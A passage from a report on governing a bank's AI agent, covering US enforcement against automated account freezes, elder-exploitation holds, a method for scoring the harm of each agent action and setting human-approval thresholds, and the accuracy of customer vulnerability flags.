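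The CFPB found the denials and freezes in California unfair because they caused substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. It also found that the bank acted abusively when it ran the filter on more than 11,000 claims it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Whatever their health or age, those customers could not protect their interests, because the bank's process gave them no control over how or when it would decide their claims.

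The bank had to pay a $100 million penalty and compensate customers. PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing* reported that compensation was estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined the bank another $125 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

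According to an internal presentation from September 2020, the bank used the filter because deciding whether a claim was fraudulent would take a detailed review of the account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". Banks that use agents face the same shortage of reviewers. The order barred this bank from freezing these accounts "solely" on the results of an automated fraud filter, and required it to consider all the relevant information when investigating a claim. An AI agent that read the whole account history would consider far more than three indicators, but it is unclear whether a regulator would still treat it as an automated filter.

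### Wells Fargo's account freezes

Wells Fargo customers lost access to their money even though employees reviewed their accounts. From at least 2011 to October 2016, an automated system flagged accounts with suspicious deposits for this review. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), when the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. Customers had no access to any of their money for an average of at least two weeks.

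The freezes affected more than a million customers. Wells Fargo agreed to pay them over $160 million, with at least $150 for each customer who qualified for compensation. It also paid a $1.7 billion penalty, which covered car loans, mortgages and other conduct as well as the freezes. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The CFPB found the freezes unfair. It required the bank to use a milder measure, such as holding only the suspicious deposit, where that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. Employee review did not prevent the harm, because the bank's usual response to a suspicious deposit was too severe. A bank whose agent can only block whole accounts has the same problem, however good its reviewers are. Letting the agent hold a single payment may protect customers more than adding an approval step.

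The same order shows how small sums can add up. Wells Fargo told customers that it would waive a monthly fee, usually $10 or $12, if they made ten or more "debit card purchases and/or payments", but it counted only debit card transactions. The CFPB found this deceptive, and the bank agreed to pay more than $141 million to over 4 million account holders, an average of about $35 each.

### Enforcement in late 2026

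The ban itself has not changed since those orders, but in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew much of its guidance (67 documents). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The documents included a 2023 policy statement on abusive practices, which America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* describes as a broad interpretation of the term. The CFPB did not dispute the documents' reasoning, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). A bank can still read the 2023 statement for its reasoning, but it can't assume that the CFPB would apply it now.

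Federal enforcement has also fallen sharply. By August 2026, the CFPB had brought one enforcement action since President Trump returned to office, with a penalty of $1, according to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration’s Plan for Protecting Consumers?*. The agency had dismissed or resolved dozens of older cases. A staff member told ProPublica that examiners now had three weeks for work that used to take eight, and had to rely on companies' own findings.

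Congress has cut the CFPB's funding by about half (Mogilnicki and Bartholomew, 2026, *Playing Politics with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). In June an appeals court blocked an attempt to fire nearly two-thirds of its staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The nominee for director, Brian Johnson, told senators he could not think of a decision by the previous acting director that he disagreed with. In December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging the Senate to confirm him (2026, *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson*).

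The CFPB's handling of Bilt, whose credit cards people use to pay rent, illustrates the new approach. When Bilt relaunched its cards in February 2026, customers reported late or duplicate rent payments and frozen cards. Many could not get past a chatbot to a person, and some said Bilt's AI support system gave them false information. CFPB officials met the company and opened no investigation. The CFPB argues that this got customers their money within weeks, whereas a court case could have taken years. But that summer, nearly 1,900 Bilt customers received mistaken debt collection notices. Former officials told ProPublica that a normal examination would have looked for the root cause. Bilt says it resolved the card problems and put things right for the customers who received the notices.

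State attorneys general can still sue banks under their own states' consumer laws. In December 2025, New York extended its main consumer law to cover unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. States can also enforce the federal ban, though generally against a national bank only where the CFPB has issued a regulation. According to the mortgage software company DocMagic, the withdrawn documents include a 2022 rule that described these enforcement powers. The powers come from the Dodd-Frank Act, so they remain.

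Federal bank regulators, not the FTC, apply Section 5 to banks. The FTC can use it against many other companies, including financial technology firms and suppliers of AI agents.

A bank that loosened its approval tiers because the CFPB is less active would be taking a risk. The CFPB generally has three years to sue after it discovers a violation, and it could discover one long after the agent acted. Its leaders may have changed by then. A future investigator would also have the agent's logs, which record in detail what it did.

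### Holds to protect older customers

The closest US counterpart to the FCA's guidance on vulnerable customers concerns elder financial exploitation, in which someone steals from an older person or tricks them out of money. In the year to June 2023, financial institutions filed about 155,000 reports of suspected cases, involving roughly $27 billion of suspicious activity, according to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

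In December 2024 the CFPB, the federal bank regulators, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and state regulators issued a joint statement on elder financial exploitation. They created no new requirements but suggested that banks train staff, let customers name a trusted contact, and hold suspicious transactions where the law allows it.

Whether the law allows a hold depends on the type of firm and the state. A bank that refuses a valid instruction can be liable for the customer's losses, so it needs a legal basis for the delay. Several laws and rules deal with suspected exploitation, and only some of them provide one:

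| Law or rule | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Safe Act (2018) | Banks, brokers and other financial firms, with trained staff | Protection from liability for reporting suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over; no power to hold |
| Rule 2165 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator | Brokerage firms | A hold of up to 15 business days, with extensions, for customers aged 65 or over and for younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their interests |
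| State hold laws | Banks, in states that have such a law | Varies; in Texas, a hold of ten business days after the bank reports its suspicion, and longer if an investigating agency asks |

Suppose an 80-year-old customer asks the agent to move £12,000 from savings to a current account, and the next day to send it to somebody she has never paid before. The first transfer is harmless by itself, but the two together could be for a house repair or part of a theft. In a state with a hold law, the bank could delay the second payment if it had good reason, beyond her age, to suspect exploitation.

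FINRA's rule also limits who can place, extend or end a hold. A brokerage firm must name the job titles of those who can, and they must work in a supervisory, compliance or legal role. An AI agent could spot the pattern and alert one of them, but a person must decide to stop the customer's payment. No similar rule requires a person to approve letting the payment through.

Age is a much cruder test of vulnerability than the FCA's four drivers. It covers a healthy 70-year-old accountant and misses a 40-year-old who has just lost her husband. It is easy to check, though, because banks already hold dates of birth. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act limits how lenders can use age in credit decisions, so a bank should not assume it can use age when the agent cuts an overdraft.

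### What each country's rules imply for a harm score

A harm score rates how badly an action could hurt the customer, separately from its monetary value to the bank. Neither country's rules require a harm score, but both sets of rules give a bank reasons to score some actions higher than others.

| Question | UK rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| What harm counts? | Foreseeable harm, including harm from an omission | For unfairness, substantial injury, usually financial |
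| Whose circumstances matter? | The target market's, and the individual customer's | Consumers' in general, or those of a group that the practice targets |
| Does it matter how many people are affected? | Repeated complaints make harm easier to foresee | Small injuries to many people can count as substantial |
| What if the customer could have avoided the harm? | The firm must still consider what support the customer needed | If customers could reasonably have avoided it, the practice is not unfair |
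| Can benefits justify the harm? | Some protective friction is acceptable | The unfairness test weighs them directly |

The UK rules support varying the score by customer, so cancelling an insurance payment should score higher for a recent widow than for most people. The US tests mostly assess a practice across all the customers it affects, although a customer's inability to protect themselves can matter under the abusiveness test.

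The UK and US rules agree most closely on the account block, since a long loss of access to wages is serious under both. They differ more on digital statements. In the UK, switching a customer who can't go online to digital statements deserves a high score even if the customer loses no money. In the US, the switch would be hard to call unfair unless it cost customers money or was likely to, though a misleading message about it could be deceptive even before any loss.

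A bank that wanted to satisfy both could score each action separately on the worst harm it is likely to do to a single customer and on how many customers the same mistake could reach before anyone noticed. The £25 refund would score low on individual harm, but high on reach if a fault affected 40,000 customers.

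## How to score the harm an action could do to a customer

The illustrative bank rates the harm each of its six actions could do to the customer, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). It lists the ways an action could hurt someone, rates the worst of them, and weighs any money at stake against what the customer can afford to lose. It then combines that harm score with scores for value and reversibility, and compares the harm of acting with the harm of waiting for approval. Finally, it adds up small harms that would not show up in any single score. Another bank could reasonably set different cut-offs.

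The engineers who build agents shouldn't score harm alone, because they tend to think first of wrong amounts and wrong accounts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire that Canadian government departments must complete when they automate decisions, recommends using a team with mixed expertise. A bank's team could include complaints and debt collection staff, who hear what happened to the customer afterwards.

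### List the ways the action could hurt someone

An agent can hurt a bank's customer in six main ways:

- Lost money, such as a fee, extra interest or a payment to the wrong person.
- Lost access to funds, when the money still belongs to the customer but they can't spend it.
- Missed essential payments, such as rent or energy bills.
- Lost cover, when an insurance policy lapses.
- Distress, for example when a supermarket till refuses a customer's card.
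- Exclusion from a channel, when the customer can no longer deal with the bank in the way they are able to.

One action can cause several kinds of harm. A £300 overdraft cut might make a rent payment bounce, which leads to a late fee and an unpleasant call from the landlord. It doesn't matter that the categories overlap, because their purpose is only to stop the team from recording £300 as the whole harm.

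The list of harms should include those caused by actions that follow the bank's policy, such as a correctly applied cut to an overdraft limit that leaves a customer unable to buy food.

In *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, Manchanda and Lovegrove of the accounting firm Grant Thornton advise firms to define foreseeable harms in a way they can measure. For example, a bank can count cases where "the customer used to get paper statements and has not opened a digital one in 90 days", but "exclusion from a channel" is too vague to measure.

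### Rate the worst harm on the list

The team starts with severity, meaning how bad the harm would be for a customer it reached.

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing the customer would mind | The bank refunds £25 it did not owe |
| 1 | A nuisance that ends within a day or so | One bill bounces and the customer pays it again |
| 2 | Cost or trouble lasting weeks | No sight of the account for two months |
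| 3 | The customer cannot pay for something essential | A rent payment fails |
| 4 | A threat to the customer's home, health or whole income | A flood in an uninsured house; no access to any money for days |

Three questions then move the score up or down by a point, within the limits of 0 and 4.

**How likely is the harm?** The team estimates how many customers would suffer the harm if the agent wrongly took this action on 100 of them. If the estimate is fewer than one, the team takes a point off the score.

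**How soon would the customer notice?** If most of the customers it harmed would take more than a month, the team adds a point.

The team takes a point off the harm score if the bank could put everything right, including knock-on costs, within a day of hearing about the harm.

For the cancelled home insurance, the team scores severity at 4. Very few homes flood or burn in any given month, so the team lowers the score to 3. The insurer would probably write to the customer about the missed payment within a few weeks, so the team does not add a point for slow discovery. It does not subtract one for easy repair either, because setting up a new direct debit would not cover a flood that had already happened.

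The switch to digital statements starts at 2. Paper statements usually come once a month, so most customers who rely on them would probably take more than a month to notice that they had stopped. That raises the score to 3, but the bank can quickly restart the paper statements and send the missing ones, so the score returns to 2. The £12,000 transfer starts at 1 because it could cause a bill payment to bounce, and falls to 0 because that seldom happens. The fraud block stays at 4 because it would harm almost any honest customer it affected.

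The harm score excludes the agent's error rate because that rate can change whenever the bank installs a new model, while a flood in an uninsured house does the customer the same harm whichever model is in use. The bank can use the error rate to decide how many actions to sample.

Rare harms lose only one point because multiplying impact by likelihood, as many risk scales do, can make a severe but unlikely harm count as a low risk. In the *Risk identification and assessment tool* from IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, a product of 15 or more is a high risk, 10 to 14 is medium, and anything lower is low. If both scores run from 1 to 5, the worst possible harm with the lowest likelihood gets 5 × 1 = 5, so the uninsured house would count as a low risk. A trivial harm that is certain to happen, such as a mildly annoying text message, would also get 5.

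### Scale money to the customer's means

A £50 loss can harm one customer more than a £5,000 loss harms another, depending on how much money each has to spare. The bank can estimate this by taking the money a customer can access now, including any unused overdraft, and subtracting the essential bills due before their next income arrives.

Suppose a customer has £120 in her account, no overdraft, and an £80 energy bill due before she gets paid on Friday. She has £40 to spare, and a mistaken £50 charge equals 125% of that. For another customer with £200,000 in savings, a £5,000 loss equals 2.5% of those savings.

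| Share of spare money lost | Severity |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0 |
| 1% to 50% | 1 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 2 |
| Over 100% | 3 |
| Over 100%, and more than a month's income | 4 |

The £50 charge rates 3 and the £5,000 loss rates 1. The bank may want to set a minimum rating for large losses, since wealthy customers are also entitled to their money. If the minimum were 2 for any loss over £1,000, the £5,000 loss would rate 2, still below the £50 charge.

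The same calculation explains why the overdraft cut is serious. A customer whose only spare money is £280 of unused overdraft loses all of it to a £300 cut, so the cut rates 3. The follow-up questions don't change that rating, because the harm is likely, the customer finds out when the bank first refuses a payment, and the bank can't easily undo a missed rent payment.

This estimate can be badly wrong because the bank sees only the accounts it holds. If a customer has savings elsewhere, the bank will score the loss too high and review the action unnecessarily. Scoring a loss too low because the customer has debts elsewhere is the worse mistake. The team can therefore base the standard score on a customer with little money to spare, and use live balances only to raise an individual's score.

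### Combine harm with value and reversibility

The bank now has scores for each action's harm, value and difficulty of reversal. The value score is 0 if no money is involved, 1 below £100, 2 below £1,000, 3 below £10,000 and 4 for £10,000 or more. The reversal score runs from 0, if the bank can undo the action alone in minutes, to 4, if nobody can undo it. It is 1 if undoing the action needs an identity check first, and 2 if it needs another firm's help. The reversal score covers only the action itself, such as the cancelled direct debit, because the harm score already covers whether the bank can repair what happened to the customer.

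A common way to combine scores is a weighted average. Suppose the bank gives value half the weight and splits the rest equally:

combined score = 0.5 × value + 0.25 × difficulty of reversal + 0.25 × harm

The fraud block has scores of 0, 1 and 4, so its weighted average is 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The transfer between the customer's own accounts has scores of 4, 0 and 0, so its weighted average is 2.0. If the bank reviews everything that scores 2 or more, a person checks the harmless transfer but not the block.

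The alternative is to take the highest of the three scores. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Action | Value | Difficulty of reversal | Harm | Weighted average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a £25 fee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Move £12,000 between own accounts | 4 | 0 | 0 | **2.0** | **4** |
| Cancel a home insurance direct debit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | **3** |
| Switch statements to digital | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | **2** |
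| Cut an overdraft limit by £300 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.75 | **3** |
| Block an account on suspicion of fraud | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | **4** |

Actions in bold reach the threshold of 2. The weighted average selects only the transfer, as a plain £1,000 limit did, so scoring harm has not changed the result. An action that moves no money can reach 2 under this formula only if it scores 4 for both harm and difficulty of reversal.

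Putting half the weight on harm and a quarter on each of the others helps. The block and the insurance cancellation then both average 2.25, the overdraft cut reaches 2.0, and the transfer falls to 1.0. But an action that could stop someone paying the rent would still average only 1.5 if it cost the bank nothing and was easy to undo, because any average lets low scores offset a high one. Standard Intelligence's *Risk scoring and calibration*, a compliance guide for the EU's AI law, avoids this by multiplying likelihood by the highest of four impact ratings. A single vendor wrote the guide, so it shows that the method is in use but not that it works well.

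Taking the highest score picks out five of the six actions for review, so staff have more cases to check. Suppose that each week the agent makes 3,000 transfers between customers' own accounts, 4,000 switches to digital statements, 1,500 overdraft cuts, 800 fraud blocks and 200 insurance cancellations. Staff would review 3,000 cases a week under the weighted average and 9,500 under the highest-score rule. At five minutes a case, their weekly work would rise from 250 hours to about 790.

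The bank can reduce the number of reviews without going back to averages. If it scores the money at risk rather than the money moved, the own-account transfer gets a value score near 0, which removes 3,000 reviews. If it also raises the threshold to 3, the 4,000 statement switches no longer need approval, and it can check a sample of them afterwards. That leaves 2,500 reviews, fewer than under the average, and they cover the three actions most likely to hurt someone.

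Under the highest-score rule, one over-cautious rating is enough to send every action of that type to a person, so the team has to be able to justify each 3 or 4 it gives.

### Rate the harm of waiting

The combined score shows which actions a person should review, but not whether the review should happen before or after the action. To decide that, the bank also needs to rate, on the same scale, how much the customer would suffer if the request waited in a queue until the next day.

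| Action | Harm of acting wrongly | Harm of a day's wait | Why waiting hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a £25 fee | 0 | 1 | The customer is short of £25 for another day |
| Move £12,000 between own accounts | 0 | 2 | A house deposit may be due |
| Cancel a home insurance direct debit | 3 | 1 | The customer may pay for a month they did not want |
| Switch statements to digital | 2 | 0 | It does not |
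| Cut an overdraft limit by £300 | 3 | 1 | The customer may borrow a little more than they can repay |
| Block an account on suspicion of fraud | 4 | 4 | A thief may empty the account |

Approval in advance makes sense when a wrong action would do more harm than a day's wait, as with the insurance cancellation and the overdraft cut. For the transfer, the wait would do more harm, so a bank that wants to review it should do so after it has gone through.

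The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests that a person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as one on a health insurance claim. For agents that handle customers' money, it also suggests human approval above a certain transaction value. A value threshold used alone would bring back the problem of the £12,000 transfer, but the report lists it as one control among many.

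Blocking an account for suspected fraud and leaving it open both score 4, so the bank has to compare when each harm happens. A thief does most of the damage in the first hour, whereas the harm to an honest customer grows the longer the block lasts. An hour without a card is a nuisance, a night without one might mean a missed train home, and a weekend without money is severe. The agent should therefore block the account immediately, and a person should review the block before it seriously harms an honest customer, with one hour as a reasonable limit.

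A time limit is useful only if the bank has the staff to meet it. Eight hundred blocks a week is nearly five an hour, day and night. If each takes ten minutes to review, one person would be busy for about 48 minutes of an average hour and would fall behind whenever fraud surged, so the bank needs at least two people on duty, including on Friday nights. It also has to decide what happens to a block that nobody reviews within the hour. If the block lifted automatically, a thief could wait and then take the money. A better default might be to keep new payments frozen, let existing direct debits go out, and alert a manager.

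The block now has two harm scores, 4 if nobody reviews it until Monday and about 1 if someone reviews it within the hour. The bank should record both, using the higher score to decide whether the action needs a control and the lower one to check whether the control is enough. If the team recorded only the 1, someone might later decide that the night shift that reviews it is too expensive for a low-risk action, and cancel the shift.

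### Add up the small harms

An agent can do a customer real harm without taking any action that scores above 1. Mills warns that when AI makes "thousands of micro-decisions over time", it becomes unclear whether customers understand what is happening, and they may be harmed before they know it. Manchanda and Lovegrove make a similar point about showing that customers understood. Approval tiers also handle small decisions poorly because they judge each action alone.

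The bank can cap the total harm that agents may do to each customer without a person's approval. Software adds up the harm scores of everything the agents have done to a customer in the past 30 days. Suppose the cap is 4 points. On 2 June an agent brings forward a customer's credit card payment date, on 9 June it charges her a £25 fee, on 15 June it lowers her daily cash limit, and on 22 June it moves her letters to email. Each action scores 1 for her. On 27 June an agent tries to charge another fee, which would take the total to 5, so the software holds the request for a person to decide. If the fee can wait until 3 July, the 2 June action will no longer count and the agent can charge the fee without approval.

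Points are crude, and the bank can score repeated financial losses better by adding them up and rating the total as a single loss. Suppose a customer is paid weekly and usually has £90 to spare. A £25 fee takes 28% of that and rates 1. Her next wages top up the account, so her balance doesn't show a pattern of repeated fees. But four such fees in a month come to £100, which would rate 3 as a single loss. Four small losses probably hurt her less than one large one, so this method overstates the harm, but it prompts someone to ask why she keeps paying the fee.

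A few details determine whether a cap works:

- It has to include every agent. If the lending agent and the payments agent keep separate totals, each can reach 4.
- A refund of a fee should cancel that fee's points, but a goodwill payment for something else should not. Otherwise an agent could offset a harmful action with an unrelated £10.
- Urgent protective actions, such as a fraud block, should count towards the total, but the cap should never delay them.
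- The reviewer needs to see all the actions behind the total. The last one will usually look harmless.

The bank can also limit how often the agent takes an action across all accounts, to catch a fault that harms many customers once each, which a per-customer cap would miss. The agent cuts about 1,500 overdraft limits in a normal week, or a little over 200 a day. If it has cut 600 by noon, something has probably gone wrong, and the software should pause that action until a person has reviewed the cuts. Pausing only the overdraft cuts would let the agent keep blocking stolen accounts. The FSB describes a range of such stops, from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the system to people.

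### How published scales treat the customer

Several regulators and governments have published scales for rating AI risk, but most rate a whole system or use case, not a single action. The illustrative bank's agent might count as one use case, "account servicing", with one rating for both a £25 refund and a fraud block. A bank can take ideas from these scales, but it has to apply them to each action separately.

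*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a paper by Singapore's bank supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, describes how banks there rate AI risk. Most considered impact, the complexity of the AI and how far they relied on it. Impact covered financial, operational, regulatory and reputational effects on the bank, its customers and other stakeholders together. A definition that broad puts a regulatory fine and a customer's missed rent into the same rating, and the fine is easier to put a number on. A few banks defined impact in more detail for each business function, which is closer to what a bank needs for scoring an agent's actions. In lending, for example, "high impact" could mean that a customer loses access to credit they are already using.

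In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines under which financial firms would assess at least those three dimensions. Firms would rate each use of AI before and after controls are applied, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. The guidelines were still under review when MAS released a practical toolkit in March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

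The FSB also asks for ratings before and after controls, and it separates risk from materiality, which is how important a use of AI is to the firm's survival, critical operations and legal obligations. An agent that does a minor task may still have access to a lot of sensitive data, and could seriously harm customers if it exceeded its limits. Switching statements to digital is a minor task for the bank, so a rating based on materiality alone would probably miss the harm to a customer who can't go online.

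The JFSC, Jersey's financial regulator, comes closest to offering a scale that a bank could adapt. Its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026) sets out three levels of impact and treats customer impact and reversibility as separate factors. At the lowest level, an error affects customers indirectly or not at all and is easy to correct. At the highest, the effect is direct and significant or hard to remedy, and the firm would struggle to reverse it quickly. The guidance also tells firms to consider whether an output could deny someone a service, close an account or block a transaction, none of which depends on an amount of money.

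A bank has to be careful with the medium level, which includes direct effects on customers if there is "meaningful human review". That works for classifying a system whose controls already exist. But if the bank is still deciding whether to require a review, the rating depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

The Canadian questionnaire adds up points from 65 risk questions, and a list that long can dilute the weight given to effects on people. Of a possible 169 points, 52 are for impact, which includes effects on health, rights and economic interests as well as their duration and reversibility, and 55 are for data. A system with the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere would score 31%, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat classes as "moderate", the second of four levels. In practice such a system would collect points in other areas too, but it would need about 35 more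 to count as high impact.

| Scale | What it rates | Where harm to the customer comes in | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* | Banks' uses of AI | Within "impact", together with harm to the bank | Each bank's own method |
| JFSC | A use of AI | A separate factor, next to reversibility | Judgement, with three levels |
| FSB | A use of AI | Within risk, apart from materiality | Each firm's own method |
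| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | A system for government decisions | Within impact, 52 of 169 points | Points total |
| IndiaAI | Each risk the user identifies | Within the impact score | Impact × likelihood |
| Standard Intelligence | A risk from an AI system | Mainly health and safety, and fundamental rights | Highest impact × likelihood |

None of these scales adjusts a loss for the customer's means or rates the harm of waiting for approval, but some do consider time. IndiaAI has a separate score for "risk velocity", which usually means how quickly a risk takes effect. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tool described the lowest impacts as "reversible and brief" and the highest as "irreversible and perpetual".

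### Signs of a bad score

A common problem is that every action lands in the middle tier. Sometimes this happens because scorers avoid 0 and 4, knowing that nobody will criticise a 2. Sometimes it happens because of the formula. Under the weighted average, the six actions all fall between 0.5 and 2.0 on a scale of 0 to 4. The bank then checks a sample of everything and gives no special attention to the actions that could lead to someone losing their home.

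The team should also compare the harm column with the value column. The two will agree for some actions, but if they rise and fall together across the whole list, the scorers have probably rated the amount of money in both. In the illustrative bank's table, the action with the highest value has a harm score of 0.

The Canadian instructions tell users to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is the wrong default for a harm score, because the team is most likely to lack information about the customers it hears from least. If nobody knows how many customers would miss their paper statements, the bank should err towards a higher score for the switch until it finds out.

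A harm score that falls just after a manager complains about the review queue is suspect unless the team can point to new evidence. If the bank has good reason to review fewer actions, it should openly raise the threshold for review and not change the harm scores.

The most informative test of the scores uses the bank's own complaints. The team can take the last 200 cases in which the bank compensated a customer for something an agent did, and look up the score each action had at the time. If many of the worst cases came from actions that scored 0 or 1, the scores are wrong. This test misses people who never complain, so the team should also phone a random sample of customers affected by low-scoring actions and ask what happened next.

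## How accurate vulnerability flags are

A bank can give an action a higher harm score for a particular customer, such as a recent widow, only if its records suggest that she is more exposed to harm than most. An agent usually learns this from a vulnerability flag. A bank can measure its flags' accuracy by their precision, the share of flagged customers whose flag is correct, and their recall, the share of customers needing a flag who have one. The evidence suggests that low recall is usually the bigger problem, because most vulnerable customers never tell a financial firm about their circumstances.

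### How many customers should have a flag

The latest UK estimate, from the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), is that 49% of adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. The survey is based on 17,950 interviews with adults at randomly chosen addresses between February and June 2024. The share was higher in October 2020, at 53%. Brown's *Financial vulnerability surges to 27.7m during Covid-19 pandemic* linked that figure to the economic disruption of the time.

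The survey counts people as vulnerable if they give at least one qualifying answer to questions about specific circumstances, such as a recent bereavement or very low confidence with money. The result therefore depends on the list of questions. With the shorter list that the FCA has used since 2017, the 2024 figure is 44%, about 2.7 million fewer people than with the longer list.

Both lists leave some people out. The survey does not cover domestic abuse or poor literacy, and people who are very ill or never go online are less likely to take part.

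Few published figures show what share of customers banks flag as vulnerable, and the nearest evidence is about investment firms. According to the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), 24% of portfolio managers and 49% of stockbroking firms with retail clients had not identified any vulnerable customers. Their clients are probably richer than average, but that can't explain finding none, because 37% of adults have a characteristic of vulnerability even in households with an income of £50,000 or more.

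### Precision and recall at the illustrative bank

The illustrative bank has flagged 80,000 of its 1,000,000 customers as vulnerable. Half of its customers have a characteristic of vulnerability, which is close to the national figure.

| | Has a characteristic | Has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Not flagged | 440,000 | 480,000 | 920,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

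precision = 60,000 ÷ 80,000 = 75%

recall = 60,000 ÷ 500,000 = 12%

A flag at this bank is fairly good evidence that a customer has some characteristic of vulnerability, but the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that they have none. Of the 920,000 customers without a flag, 48% have a characteristic, compared with 50% of all customers. An agent that treats "no flag" as "not vulnerable" will therefore be wrong about nearly half of these customers.

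Those figures cover customers with any characteristic of vulnerability, but an agent must check whether a particular action could hurt a particular customer. Suppose 50,000 customers could not keep track of their accounts without paper statements, and 15,000 of them have a vulnerability flag.

precision for this need = 15,000 ÷ 80,000 = about 19%

recall for this need = 15,000 ÷ 50,000 = 30%

Four in five flagged customers would be fine with digital statements, and 35,000 customers who need paper statements have no flag. The flag is still somewhat informative, since a flagged customer is about five times as likely to need paper as an unflagged one. But if the 4,000 customers whom agents switch to digital statements each week are typical, about 200 of them need paper, and 140 of those have no flag.

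### What customers tell their banks

The customer is the most direct source of a flag. For the FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024), Critical Research surveyed 1,500 adults in March and April 2024, mostly through online panels but partly face to face, and held longer phone interviews with 20 people. About 1,000 of those surveyed had characteristics of vulnerability. The FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025) reports that 42% of this group had told a financial firm about their circumstances, but only 19% said a firm had encouraged them to.

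The question covered every bank, insurer and lender a person had dealt with, so the share who have told their main bank is presumably lower. A bank that relied on disclosure alone would have a recall of 42% even if all of the 42% had told that bank and its staff had recorded every case correctly.

A quarter of the vulnerable customers said they would feel uncomfortable explaining their situation to a firm. The survey asked them why:

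| Reason for discomfort | Share |
|---|---|
| Embarrassed | 37% |
| Don't want different treatment | 24% |
| Might get a worse deal | 23% |
| Didn't know the firm would help | 19% |
| Security concerns | 16% |

Discomfort only partly explains why vulnerable customers don't tell firms about their circumstances. If 58% had told nobody and 25% felt uncomfortable about doing so, at least 33% had told nobody even though they didn't feel uncomfortable. Many of them may have seen no reason to tell anyone. One woman had not told any firm about her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them". That may be true of most of what a bank does, but her condition would matter to the bank if a long hospital stay left her unable to deal with a blocked account.

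Others keep quiet because they expect the bank to respond in a way they don't want. A man with a gambling addiction assumed that his bank would just stop him from gambling, which was not how he wanted to tackle the addiction. A bank that responds to every disclosure with new restrictions will probably hear about fewer gambling problems.

People who did tell a firm mostly reported good treatment. Of 412 such customers, 74% agreed that the firm asked the right questions, 57% felt it cared, and 58% said it made changes. The FCA's press release says the last group got the support they needed, which is slightly stronger than the survey's wording. Only about a quarter of all vulnerable customers seem to have told a firm and seen anything change (58% of the 42% who told one). The 74% may not hold for those who stayed silent, since the customers who spoke up perhaps did so because they expected a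 helpful answer.

The research also found that people with mental health conditions or anxiety were among the least likely to reveal that they were struggling, and that older people felt more comfortable telling a firm than younger people did. In the Financial Lives survey, about 25% of adults under 35 had a mental health condition, compared with 5% of those aged 75 or over. Flags based on disclosure will therefore tend to miss many younger customers.

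Some customers can't disclose a problem because they haven't noticed it. In interviews for *The digitalisation of finance management skills in dementia since the COVID-19 pandemic*, some carers said they realised only in hindsight that their relative had begun to lose the ability to manage money before the diagnosis. One woman's husband, who had always kept meticulous accounts, had been changing standing orders. To an AI agent, those changes would have looked like valid requests from the right customer.

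### What staff write down

Staff can notice vulnerability that a customer doesn't mention. The charity Money and Mental Health tests banks by sending in researchers who pose as customers, and *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice* (Stevens, 2026) reports that some banks spot signs of vulnerability and get these customers to the right team faster.

A note about a customer's vulnerability is often a guess. "Seemed confused" could mean that the customer has early dementia, that the phone line was bad or that the bank's letter was badly worded. One customer in the FCA's research had a hearing aid that briefly failed during a call, and the call dropped. The bank might have recorded that she hung up, but she explained what had happened, and it began emailing her a summary of each call in case she had missed something.

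An accurate note about a customer's needs does not help if staff don't read it. When the FCA looked at how seven banks and building societies handled bereavements and powers of attorney, it found call handlers at some firms who did not check the needs already recorded for a customer. The trade body UK Finance says customers have to explain themselves repeatedly because records are not centralised. A blind woman told the FCA's researchers that firms often asked her to read out a reference number. She said they always made an adjustment eventually, but never remembered it the next time.

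An AI agent can solve the problem of unread notes, because software can check the record before every action. But staff write those notes from what they hear when they talk to customers, so if agents take over most of those conversations, staff will hear less and record less. The FCA already finds that firms whose customers deal with them mainly online have particular trouble identifying vulnerability. A bank could recover some of the lost information by giving customers another way to provide it. One digital firm has a box in its app where customers can describe their circumstances and how these affect the way they use their account.

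### What bank records show before dementia

Transaction data covers nearly every customer, including those who never call. The best evidence on what it can show is about dementia and the loss of financial capacity (the ability to manage one's own money).

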